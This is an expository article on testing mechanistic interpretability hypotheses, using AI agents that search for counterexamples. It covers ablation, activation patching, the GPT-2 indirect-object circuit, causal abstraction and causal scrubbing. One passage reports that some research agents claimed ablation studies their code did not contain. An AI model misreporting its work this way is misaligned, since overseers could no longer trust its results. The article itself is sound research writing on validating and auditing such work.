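# AI agents searching for counterexamples to human-stated hypotheses about a model's mechanism

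## The proposal and the background it needs

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Researchers in the field typically produce mechanistic hypotheses, which are claims about what particular internal parts of a network compute and how those parts combine to produce a behaviour. These hypotheses are easy to believe but tedious to test. One proposal is for people to state a hypothesis precisely enough that it rules out some outcomes, and for an AI system, called the searcher, to look for a counterexample. A counterexample is an input or an intervention on which the network does something the hypothesis rules out. If the searcher finds one, people check it and then drop or narrow the hypothesis. If a determined search finds none, the hypothesis becomes somewhat more credible, though how much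 depends on how good the searcher was.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a little one that researchers have studied heavily. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. This list starts a running total at the token's position, called the residual stream, and each layer of the model reads from that total and adds to it. After the final layer, the model converts the total at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The token with the highest logit is the model's top prediction for what comes next.

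A layer contains attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads carry information between positions. A head working at one token gives a weight to that token and each earlier one, then adds a transformed copy of the information from those tokens to the residual stream. Researchers say the head "attends" to the tokens with large weights. The MLP processes each position separately. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 heads. Researchers refer to a head by its layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

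The numbers that these parts compute on a particular input are their activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can read all of them, but they have no labels until researchers supply them. A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that researchers take to represent one property of the input, such as "this name has occurred before". A circuit is a subset of the network's components that they take to carry out a particular task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) defines circuits more exactly by treating the network as a graph, in which the nodes are parts such as heads and the edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is then a subgraph responsible for some behaviour.

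Either kind of label is a guess until someone tests it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) divide the work into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and validating the descriptions. They criticise the field for commonly treating hypotheses as conclusions, which they attribute to the time and mental effort validation takes.

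### Interventions on activations

Observing activations reveals only correlations. To find out what depends on a component, researchers use ablation, which means overwriting the component's activation during a run and seeing how the output changes. The crudest version sets the activation to zero. This value is arbitrary, and later parts of the network may depend on the component's usual output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results, so they used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a reference set of sentences.

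Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with the one it has on another input, drawn at random from the data. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* argues for this method on the grounds that when people say a component does not matter for a task, they usually mean that its activation carries no information the task needs, and rarely that the component could be deleted without harm. An activation from a random other input has the usual statistical properties of the component's output but no connection to the current input. The claim that the component does not matter therefore stands if performance does not drop after the swap.

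In an interchange intervention, also called activation patching, the experimenter picks the second input on purpose. In a simple example from Sharkey and colleagues, the experimenter runs the model on "the capital of France is" but replaces one component's activation with the one it has on "the capital of Italy is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that component carries information about which country the prompt names. The experiment doesn't test for anything the two prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. A finer variant, path patching, makes the replacement only along the route from one component to another, so the rest of the network still receives the original value.

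The literature uses overlapping names for these methods. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that the resampling ablations in causal scrubbing are interchange interventions whose two inputs share the only property that matters under the hypothesis. The methods differ in how the experimenter chooses the second input, and this choice determines which claim the experiment tests.

These tools need care even in their simplest use. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared a naive way of zeroing single heads with a corrected one, which acts before the projection that follows the heads. On a controlled copying task, the effects measured by the two methods were practically uncorrelated (r = 0.057), and the methods shared none of their five most important heads. If an agent removes a head and the behaviour breaks, the result may therefore reflect a flaw in the hypothesis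 or in how the head was removed.

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example in the field is the sentence fragment "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated many such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, and GPT-2 small scored the right name higher 99.3% of the time.

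They hypothesized that the model finds the names in the sentence, discards any name that occurs twice, and outputs the one that is left. They assigned these three steps to 26 attention heads in seven groups. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, call the result a landmark, and researchers have since used it as a test case for many methods.

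| Group of heads | Role in the circuit, for the sentence above |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" onto the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Work at the second "John", attend to the first, and signal that the name is a repeat |
| Induction heads | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads wrote |
| S-inhibition heads (S for subject) | Carry the signal to the end of the sentence and turn the name movers away from "John" |
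| Name mover heads | Attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | Push down the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | Copy the name when an experimenter has knocked out the regular name movers |

Wang and colleagues found the last group of heads through a failed prediction. Three heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, do most of the name moving, so on the simplest account the behaviour should collapse without them. But when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because eight other heads took over. This result was a counterexample to the simplest account and led to a better one that includes the eight heads.

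The improved account did well on the obvious measure. With every head outside the circuit mean-ablated, the remaining 26 kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. This is a measure of faithfulness, meaning how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. But a circuit can score well here and still leave out parts the model uses, as the backup heads had just shown, so Wang and colleagues added a harder test. Call the circuit $C$, the whole model $M$, and the average logit difference $F$. Take any set $K$ of components in the circuit and knock it out of both. If the circuit really contains everything the model uses for the task, the two should go on behaving alike, and the gap

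$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should stay small for every choice of $K$.

Ten sets chosen at random gave small gaps, and so did knocking out whole groups of heads, which is what a person who understood the circuit would try first. A simple greedy search, which builds up $K$ one component at a time to make the gap as large as it can, then found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, against a total of 3.56 for the intact model. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and most had no evident meaning. The circuit had looked complete under the first two kinds of test but failed badly under the third, which differed only in searching harder for a large gap.

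### Why people state the claim and machines attack it

One clear exception refutes a general claim about a network (such as "on every sentence of this kind, these heads find the repeated name"), but no number of agreeing cases proves it. This asymmetry is familiar from Karl Popper's philosophy of science. The proposal also relies on counterexamples being easier to check than to find. Checking one means running the network on the named input with the named intervention and reading off a number, which takes moments for a model the size of GPT-2 small. Finding one can mean searching a very large space. The 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit alone have about 67 million subsets, and the input sentence can vary too.

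The same pattern occurred in mathematics in July 2026. People had posed the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant must have an inverse, and work by the AI system Claude Fable led to a three-dimensional counterexample. Terence Tao notes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it can be verified very quickly by computing one determinant, which is −2, and confirming that the map sends three different points to the same point. He also explains why blind search was unlikely to find it. The map consists of three polynomials in three variables, each of degree at most seven. A generic polynomial of this form has 120 coefficients, so there are 360 to adjust, while the cancellation needed to make the determinant constant appears to require satisfying 1,299 equations at once. *Formal Verification of an Explicit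 Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) reports that independent checks appeared on the day of the announcement.

Checking counterexamples in interpretability is somewhat harder than the comparison with mathematics suggests. Whether a determinant is constant has an exact answer, but most claims about networks hold only approximately, so someone has to decide how large a deviation counts as a counterexample. If that threshold is set in advance, the check still only requires rerunning an experiment.

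Easy checking matters more now that AI systems can run interpretability experiments by themselves. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan called the field a "dream problem" for research agents (AI systems that plan and carry out experiments), because nearly everything runs on a computer and many claims can be tested causally. Tan sees the bottleneck as reviewing and trusting what the agents produce. Some agents that Tan's group examined reported ablation studies that their code did not contain. Auditing an explanation from such an agent takes real work, but a counterexample requires much less trust because anyone can rerun it, regardless of how the agent found it.

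People should write the hypotheses mainly because they can then understand the results. If the claim is "these heads discard repeated names", a reader knows what it means if the claim survives or fails. However, the scheme can only test hypotheses that people manage to formulate. Redwood Research concedes that the behaviours of large networks might have no understandable interpretation, or none that anyone can find in practice. In that case, searchers would keep refuting human hypotheses, and people would learn mostly that their ideas were wrong, which is worth knowing but falls well short of understanding the network.

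Published labels offer plenty to challenge in the meantime. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) examined a head in another small model, Pythia-160M. Earlier work on the indirect-object task had described it as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before. Across 150 passages of general text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. Whether this refutes the label depends on its scope, the set of inputs and interventions about which a hypothesis makes a claim. The result counts against the label as a description of the head in general, but the label might still hold for the sentences used in the indirect-object task.

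### When behaviour does not settle the matter

Knowing the mechanism matters because a model's behaviour on one dataset can fit more than one rule. In the indirect-object task, "output the name that occurs only once" and "output the name that is not the subject of the last clause" pick the same word on every sentence in the original data, so the model's 99.3% score there doesn't show which rule it follows. Wang and colleagues wrote passages that distinguish the two. In one, John and Mary go to the store, a middle sentence says that Mary had a good day, and the last sentence has John giving away a bottle of milk but stops before the recipient's name. Both names now occur twice. On such passages the model preferred the wrong name (John in this example) 23% of the time, up from 0.7% on the original data, and the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23. In a control where the extra sentence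 repeated John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors.

Neither rule predicts this result. A model that tracked grammatical subjects should have kept answering Mary, and the three-step procedure, taken literally, discards both names and leaves nothing to output. The model instead preferred Mary about three times in four. Wang and colleagues say that their analysis does not cover these sentences, so the result does not refute their own, narrower hypothesis. Their idea about the mechanism did suggest where the behaviour would break down, though they acknowledge that someone could have found the sentences without it, given enough effort.

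Distinguishing two candidate mechanisms matters more when they differ in something people care about. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model with a neuron that makes it choose masculine forms in Spanish. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron might respond to the profession, which would be a bias, or to a stated gender, which would be ordinary grammar, and no example like those in the training data can show which. The searcher's job is to produce inputs that can, such as a sentence about a doctor who is a woman or a man who is not a doctor.

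The same ambiguity matters for the safety of AI systems in use. The UK government's AI Security Institute notes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended, and a system that behaves well in tests may have a mechanism that would make it behave differently elsewhere. An account of the mechanism could help if it is true. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) states that an explanation cannot support a safety guarantee without some procedure for validating that it is faithful. The same paper reports that its own circuits fall short of the standard set by causal scrubbing, even though they come from models built to be easy to interpret.

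### Where the idea comes from

Part of the scheme dates from 2022, when Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing. This procedure makes every activation replacement that a hypothesis permits and measures whether the model's behaviour persists. Redwood Research wanted an equivalent of property-based testing, in which software engineers state a property a program should always have and a tool generates inputs to try to break it. It also suggested having an adversary add detail to a hypothesis to expose what the hypothesis left out.

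A broader argument comes from the empirical sciences. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) worry that AI agents make plausible data analyses so easy to produce that claims pile up faster than anyone can verify them. They reason that if an agent can easily produce a polished analysis, it can just as easily produce serious attempts at refutation. They therefore propose what they call a falsification-first standard, under which a claim made with an agent's help should come with the best attempt to refute it.

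They illustrate the danger with a small demonstration. Two agents received the same American health survey data from 2017–2018. One was told to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood are less depressed, the other to find no such link, and both had to use defensible methods. The first reported that a depression score was 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower, p = 0.0006). The second reported an effect of practically zero (p = 0.855).

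The two results conflict less than they seem to. The second agent gave its estimate per 1 nmol/L, and in the first agent's unit its interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's −0.045. The second agent failed to detect an effect, but it did not show that there was none. The example also suggests that an AI agent told to reach a negative result and free to choose its method is likely to reach one. When agents are sent to refute a hypothesis about a network, the measurements that would count against it therefore need to be fixed beforehand.

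Fa and Culjak argue that more analysis without new experiments mostly multiplies the possible explanations, and their agents could only reanalyse old data. Interpretability is better placed in this respect than the sciences they have in mind, because an agent with access to the network can run a new experiment at any time.

In several recent interpretability systems, AI agents write the hypotheses as well as test them. In *Mechanist* (2026), people supply a topic, and one agent formulates hypotheses that the system then tests and refines. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, have an agent propose competing explanations of a feature and test them against each other. Khan and colleagues and Haklay and colleagues built agents that do the same for the components of a circuit. These agents also try to refute claims,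 but they write the claims themselves and can replace a refuted claim with a new one that fits the evidence. Under the proposal, a person states the claim, and the agent searches for counterexamples but cannot revise it. The same software could serve both purposes, and Khan and colleagues suggest using agents like theirs to stress-test circuit analyses that people have published.

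## Writing a hypothesis that can be refuted

If the searcher cannot revise the claim it attacks, whoever writes the claim has to settle beforehand what would count against it. Lee and colleagues say that a falsifiable claim needs a stable causal unit, predictable intervention effects and clear criteria for success or failure, and that many current interpretations fall short. For the person stating a hypothesis, this comes down to fixing five things:

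- the behaviour to explain, and the number that measures it
- the scope, for interventions as well as inputs
- the algorithm that the network supposedly follows, broken into intermediate steps
- the map that assigns the result of each step to a part of the network
- the tolerance, meaning how large a deviation counts as failure

An author who leaves one of these open can use it later to rescue the claim. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) therefore argues for setting numerical thresholds before the analysis. A claim that misses its threshold has then failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly replace it with a weaker one.

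### Three ways to refute a small hypothesis

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, uses a toy network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network tests whether at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. Activation A supposedly records whether the first number is above 3, B records whether the second is, and D combines the two results. The third number and activation C supposedly play no part.

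To complete the hypothesis, let the behaviour be the network's output, True or False. Let the scope be all triples of whole numbers from 0 to 9, together with every way of replacing one activation with its value on another such triple. Let the tolerance be zero. A searcher could then find three kinds of counterexample.

The simplest counterexample is an input on which the network and the algorithm disagree. Suppose the network's real cut-off for the first number is 4. Then on (4, 0, 2) the network outputs False, while the algorithm outputs True. This refutes the algorithm itself, whichever parts of the network are said to carry out its steps, because the comparison involves only inputs and outputs.

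An activation swap can expose a flaw that no input reveals. Suppose A actually records "the first number is above 3 and the second is not". The network still gives the right output on all 1,000 triples, because B catches every triple whose second number is above 3. If we run the network on (8, 0, 4) but give A the value it has on (5, 6, 7), the output should stay True under the hypothesis, because both first numbers are above 3. But A is off on (5, 6, 7), because 6 is above 3, and B is off on (8, 0, 4), so the output becomes False. This refutes the claim that A holds the first comparison, but not the claim about overall behaviour. The reverse swap, from (8, 0, 4) into (5, 6, 7), would not have exposed the flaw, since B alone keeps that output True. A searcher therefore has to choose the direction of the swap as well as the pair of inputs.

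The third number can also matter without affecting any ordinary output. Suppose C is on when the third number is above 5, and A is on when either the first number is above 3 or the third is above 5, but not both. D uses C to recover whether the first number is above 3. Changing the input from (8, 0, 4) to (8, 0, 7) flips both A and C, but the effects cancel and the output stays True. If the searcher instead runs (8, 0, 4) and replaces only C with its value on (8, 0, 7), the output becomes False. The two inputs differ only in the third number, so this refutes the claim that C and the third number play no part.

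A computer could check this whole scope by brute force, since each activation has only a million ordered pairs of triples. But the count grows quickly. *Causal Abstraction* works through a hand-built network with only 81 possible inputs. Swapping two of the network's intermediate results at once, each from its own source, already gives 81³ = 531,441 cases. A language model has too many possible input sentences to list, let alone pairs of them.

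### The formal version

The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of test into a definition. It treats the proposed algorithm as a high-level causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. *Causal Abstraction* defines an alignment between this model and the network. Each high-level variable gets its own group of network units, with no overlap between groups and any unused units set aside. A function then maps each group's activations to a value of its variable.

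Write $H$ for the algorithm, $N$ for the network, and $G_X$ for the group of units aligned with a variable $X$. Take a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. The algorithm abstracts the network if

$$N\big(b;\; G_X \leftarrow G_X(s)\big) \;=\; H\big(b;\; X \leftarrow X(s)\big)$$

for every $b$, $s$ and $X$ in scope, and likewise when several variables take values from several sources. The left side is the network's output on $b$ when the units in $G_X$ take the activations they have on $s$. The right side is the algorithm's output after the matching change. A counterexample is any choice of $b$, $s$ and $X$ for which the two sides differ. An ordinary input is the special case in which $s$ equals $b$.

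A Stanford AI Lab blog post describes a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, stores their sum in a hidden unit, and then adds the third. The stored sum should be 4 on [1, 3, 5] and 9 on [4, 5, 6]. Copying the hidden unit's value from the second run into the first should therefore produce 9 + 5 = 14, which neither input gives by itself. This test is stricter than a swap in the True-or-False network, where a wrong map can easily match the output by luck.

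The definition also limits what the searcher can count as a counterexample. An alignment built this way gives meaning only to activations that some real input produces. If an agent invents an activation pattern that no input produces, a strange output doesn't refute the hypothesis, because the hypothesis makes no prediction about that pattern. An author who wants to cover such patterns has to state what the algorithm implies for them.

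A hypothesis with more intermediate steps also gives the searcher more to test. A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that sorts lists. If the hypothesis is a single box labelled "quicksort", interventions cannot distinguish it from mergesort, because both return the same sorted list. If the hypothesis splits quicksort into several steps and assigns each to a part of the model, swaps can show that the model uses mergesort instead.

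### Claims about every case, the average case and some case

A single counterexample refutes a claim about every input in scope, even if the claim allows a tolerance. For example, if the claim is that the deviation never exceeds some amount, one larger deviation refutes it.

Many published results are averages instead. A common measure is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps on which the network and the algorithm give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* generalises this by letting the researcher choose a similarity measure, a probability distribution over interventions, a statistic such as the mean, and a cutoff. A claim of 95% agreement over the million swaps of A in the toy network, all equally likely, allows 50,000 failures. A searcher could refute it by finding more failures than that, but a fair random sample would usually be quicker. Failures from a targeted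 search can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the searcher went looking for them.

An example in *Causal Abstraction* shows that a hypothesis can hold on average and still fail on particular inputs. It compares ordinary addition with a procedure that works only in whole tens, so both the numbers and the true sum are rounded down before the comparison. The error is 10 when the final digits add up to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 pairs of digits, and zero otherwise, so the average error is 4.5. With a tolerance of 5, the procedure passes on average but fails on 7 + 8, where the error is 10.

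A claim that some set of *k* components suffices for a behaviour is much harder to refute than a claim that names the set, because a refutation has to rule out every possible set. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so "some five heads suffice" covers about 481 million sets. Whoever states the hypothesis can avoid this by naming the five heads. The claim that these heads suffice on every sentence can then be refuted with one sentence on which they don't. The claim that no five heads suffice can also be refuted with a single example, a set of five that does.

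Hypotheses often combine a claim about every case with a claim about an average. The completeness test for the indirect-object circuit covers every set of knocked-out components, but averages over sentences. The greedy search could therefore refute completeness by finding a single set that fails the test, whereas a single sentence would not be enough. The two kinds of claim also require different amounts of evidence to certify.

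### How a claim becomes irrefutable

Someone who says that a network implements an algorithm is claiming that there is at least one map between the two under which all the swaps agree. A failed swap refutes only the map that the experimenter used, and someone can always propose another.

Researchers have good reason to try more than one map, because networks often spread a piece of information over many neurons instead of keeping it in a separate group. Distributed alignment search therefore learns an alignment map, which is a reversible transformation of a layer's activations into new coordinates. The experimenter applies the map, swaps some of the new coordinates between two runs, and converts back. Training adjusts the map until the swaps produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts.

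If the map can be any reversible function, this procedure tests almost nothing. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that under five conditions, a perfectly matching map exists for any algorithm and any network. The possible inputs must be countable, as strings of text are. Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input, and must be able to produce any output given suitable activations. The network must have enough units in the right order to hold the algorithm's variables, and it must solve the task. Roughly, because the activations identify the input, the map can look up what the algorithm would do and choose activations that give that result. The map then performs the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network.

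Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice. They used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. A flexible non-linear map reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy even on models with random weights, which did not meet the theorem's last condition because they had learned nothing. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly throughout training.

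If the author of this kind of claim could refit the map after each failure, a searcher would find no counterexample that survives the refitting. That result would not be evidence about the network, since the same claim holds for an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. The test is uninformative unless the maps are restricted, but nobody has a principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

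### What it costs to restrict the map

Researchers can respond by restricting the permitted maps, usually to linear ones such as rotations. In the same Pythia experiments, linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's performance. Sutter and colleagues found this pattern suggestive but could not formally justify the linear restriction. They advise using it when there is independent reason to think the network stores the feature linearly.

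*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older argument by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who objected that loose definitions make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. The paper accepts that an unrestricted map may count as implementation in a minimal sense. But it argues that people usually want an explanation to predict what the system will do on untried inputs, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

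When Sutter and colleagues trained their flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, the match broke down. An author can therefore test a hypothesis by fitting the map on some of the inputs, freezing it, and letting the searcher look for counterexamples among the rest. The implicit claim that some map exists then becomes a claim about one particular map. If that claim covers every case, one failed swap can refute it.

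Restricting the map may rule out some of the ways networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that use "onion" representations. The direction of a vector stores which symbol occurred, and its length stores the position. A searcher limited to linear maps could reject a correct algorithm in such a network. Its counterexample would show that at least one of the algorithm and the assumption about storage was wrong, but not which. According to the paper, there were no known examples of causal variables stored non-linearly in pretrained large language models, so it is unclear how often this happens in practice.

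Linear maps can also be too permissive. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested on Pythia-1b the deliberately absurd hypothesis that the gender of a sentence's subject determines whether the verb is singular or plural, so that "the man next to the counter" takes "is" and "the woman next to the counter" takes "are". The model does not follow this rule, but swaps made with a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation still shifted its verbs as the rule predicts. The map had joined two unrelated directions in the activations, one that separates the inputs by gender and another that pushes the output towards singular or plural. Plain rotations were less effective at producing these shifts, but the paper proves that they too can make a false hypothesis appear true when stricter conditions are met.

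The same problem affected a hypothesis that researchers had taken seriously. The hypothesis, proposed in a benchmark, was that language models compute a carry variable, similar to the one people carry from the units to the tens when they add 27 and 64. *Parasite Features* found a two-dimensional part of the activations in Llama-3.1-8B that passed the swap test for this variable. Removing that part lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left it at about 99.1%. If that part had been the model's only carry signal, removing it should have made the model fail on many of the sums that need a carry.

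A hypothesis about a variable should therefore predict the effects of removing the variable as well as swapping it. The removal test has its own weakness, since other components can compensate, as the backup name movers do in the indirect-object circuit. But including both predictions gives the searcher two separate ways to refute the hypothesis.

### Rewriting "this head is a previous-token head"

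Researchers use the label "previous-token head" for two different claims. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* describes these heads as consistently attending to the previous token, while Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes them as copying information from the previous token into the next. A head could fit the first description even if later parts of the model use nothing it copies. "Induction head" is similarly ambiguous. *Some common confusion about induction heads* points out that Anthropic defined the term once as a mechanism in two-layer models and once as a behaviour on repeated random tokens.

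Even the claim about attention has no agreed threshold. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) requires an average attention weight above 0.20 on the previous token, and a clear lead over the head's scores for other roles. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) requires at least 30 times the weight that evenly spread attention would give. A head that puts a quarter of its attention on the previous token clears the 0.20 threshold. Under the other rule, it fails in a context of 101 tokens, where its weight is about 25 times the even weight, but passes in a context of 201 tokens, where its weight is about 50 times the even weight.

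The data do not supply a natural cutoff either. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) scored heads on 128 sequences of random tokens. The top three duplicate-token heads stood well apart from the rest, but the previous-token scores declined gradually from head to head. Whoever writes a hypothesis therefore has to choose a cutoff and state it.

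For one head in the indirect-object circuit, a refutable version could read as follows:

> In any sentence from the 15 templates where the repeated name is the second name mentioned, this head acts at the token after that name's first mention. It puts at least half its attention on the name and copies the name's identity, which the induction heads use to find the repeat. If we replace the head's output at that token with its output from a sentence that has a different name in that place, the induction heads' attention to the token falls by at least half. If the replacement comes from a sentence that has the same name there but differs in the first name mentioned, their attention changes by less than a tenth.

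The behaviour is now the induction heads' attention, and the scope is a family of sentences with two kinds of swap. The algorithm has two steps, recording the name and then using it. The map uses the head's own output, with no trained transformation, and the thresholds are explicit, though another author might choose different ones. Because the claim covers every such sentence, a single failure refutes it. A sentence on which the head attends elsewhere counts against the attention claim. If changing the name does not affect the induction heads, that counts against the copying claim, even if the head attends exactly as predicted.

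The stated scope also determines which evidence is relevant, which was unclear from the label on the Pythia-160M head. A claim about everything a head does needs a wider scope and is easier to refute. Another article in the Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that researchers had studied because it attends from one line break to the previous one. On other text, it also links the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words. This finding is consistent with the narrow description of the head's behaviour at line breaks, but it would refute a claim that the head does nothing else.

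AI systems also have difficulty writing a test that could refute a hypothesis. Khan and colleagues require their agent to state the prediction, the procedure, the activations to change, and the result that would support or refute its hypothesis before it runs the experiment. With the stronger language models, the agent's initial hypotheses usually fitted its observations. Failures more often came later, from problems such as incomplete test plans and code that did not run.

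## Causal scrubbing and the adversary who adds detail

The claim about the previous-token head specifies two kinds of swap, and its author had to think of both. Causal scrubbing instead derives the swaps from the hypothesis and makes many random swaps at once. Redwood Research found that false explanations can still pass this test, and proposed having an opponent edit the hypothesis as a remedy.

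### Two graphs and a correspondence

In causal scrubbing, the behaviour to explain is the average of a function $f$ over a dataset $D$, both chosen by the researcher. The function turns each input into a number, usually the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the right answer.

Chan and colleagues define a hypothesis about this behaviour as a triple, $h = (G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is a graph of the network's computation. Its nodes are calculations, and its edges show which results feed into which. Researchers may rewrite the network into any graph they like, as long as it gives the same output as $f$ on every input in $D$.
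- $I$, the interpretation, is a graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
- $c$, the correspondence, gives each node of $I$ its own counterpart in $G$. Wherever two nodes of $I$ are connected, their counterparts must be connected too.

Any node of $G$ that has no counterpart in $I$ is unimportant under the hypothesis.

If researchers think that only one direction in a component's output matters, they can rewrite $G$ to split the output into the part along that direction and a remainder, then leave the remainder out of the interpretation. They can do the same with a formula that predicts a component's activation, treating the formula's error as the remainder.

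The correspondence pairs up nodes but doesn't specify which activation stands for "yes" and which for "no". Causal scrubbing therefore tests only whether inputs that give a node of $I$ the same value are interchangeable at its counterpart in $G$. This needs no trained alignment map, so it avoids the loopholes that flexible maps create, but rewriting $G$ causes other problems.

### One scrubbed run

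The algorithm works backwards from the output. Whenever it needs an activation, it picks a random input from those equivalent at that point under the hypothesis. It then repeats the procedure for everything that feeds into the activation.

Take the True-or-False network from the previous section, in which A supposedly checks the first number, B checks the second, D combines the results, and C and the third number play no part. If the reference input is (8, 0, 4), whose correct label is True, a run could go like this:

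1. For D, the algorithm needs an input on which at least one of the first two numbers is above 3. It draws (2, 7, 9).
2. For A, it needs an input whose first number, like the 2, is not above 3. It draws (1, 5, 3) and keeps only the 1. The other two numbers should not affect A, so it takes them from a random triple and computes A on (1, 2, 5).
3. For B, it needs a second number that is above 3, like the 7. It draws a 9, fills in the rest at random, and computes B on (7, 9, 1).
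4. For C, any triple will do, so it computes C on (3, 6, 1).
5. D combines these three activations, and the algorithm scores the result against the label of (8, 0, 4).

The run takes only the label from the original input, yet the output should still be True. The average score over many such runs is the scrubbed expectation, $E_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, D)$, which should be close to the ordinary average of $f$ over $D$ if the hypothesis is correct.

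Chan and colleagues prove that this procedure gives each node of the interpretation the same joint distribution of inputs as an ordinary run, and makes everything else as random as that constraint allows. It therefore destroys any correlation that the hypothesis leaves out. A comment on *Practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* describes the method as computing one particularly aggressive prediction of a hypothesis.

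The procedure also forces researchers to settle questions they may not have considered, such as whether the replacements for two unimportant activations may come from different inputs or must come from the same one. Each answer corresponds to a slightly different hypothesis, and the one that allows different inputs is stronger. By default, the algorithm uses one random input for all the unimportant activations that feed into a given node, and another for the next node. It also visits a node once for every path that leads to it, so in the worst case its running time grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

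### Why the replacements come from real inputs

Causal scrubbing uses resampling ablation throughout, and Chan and colleagues give examples of how mean and zero ablation can mislead. A component's average activation may be a value it never takes on a real input, so training has not determined how the model responds to that value. Suppose the model happens to give larger answers at that value, even though the component is irrelevant to the task. Mean ablation then makes the component look useful on data where the model tends to guess too high, and harmful on data where it tends to guess too low.

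Zero ablation can also hide a component that matters. In another of their examples, a model normally relies on two modules, M1 and M2. Its training sometimes switched modules off at random, so it learned to use a third module, M3, whenever M2 is off. Setting M2's output to zero therefore activates M3, and M2 appears to do nothing. Replacing M2's output with its output on another input instead gives the model the wrong information, and its performance drops.

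### The parenthesis checker

Redwood Research tried the method on a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer, trained to classify strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and, reading from left to right, the closing ones never outnumber the opening ones. The model classifies 99.99% of randomly generated strings correctly.

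The hypothesis had three parts. The first was that only three heads pass important information directly to the output: heads 1.0 and 2.0, which check that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal and that the string starts with an opening parenthesis, and head 2.1, which checks that the nesting depth never goes negative. The second was that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their input from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 records the proportion of opening parentheses in the whole string. The third was that head 2.1 reads every position, and that each position shows whether the depth is negative there.

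To put the scrubbed loss on a common scale, the researchers calculated the percentage of loss recovered:

$$100 \times \frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

The intact model's loss, $L_{\text{model}}$, was 0.0003. $L_{\text{shuffled}}$, the loss after randomly reassigning the correct labels among the strings, was 4.30.

| Claims tested | Loss recovered |
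|---|---|
| First | 93% |
| First and second | 88% |
| First and third | 84% |
| All three | 72% |

The middle rows fall short by 12 and 16 points, which add up to the last row's 28-point shortfall. More specific claims permit more replacements, so small errors have more chances to hurt the result. With all three claims, a single run can combine up to 51 different inputs.

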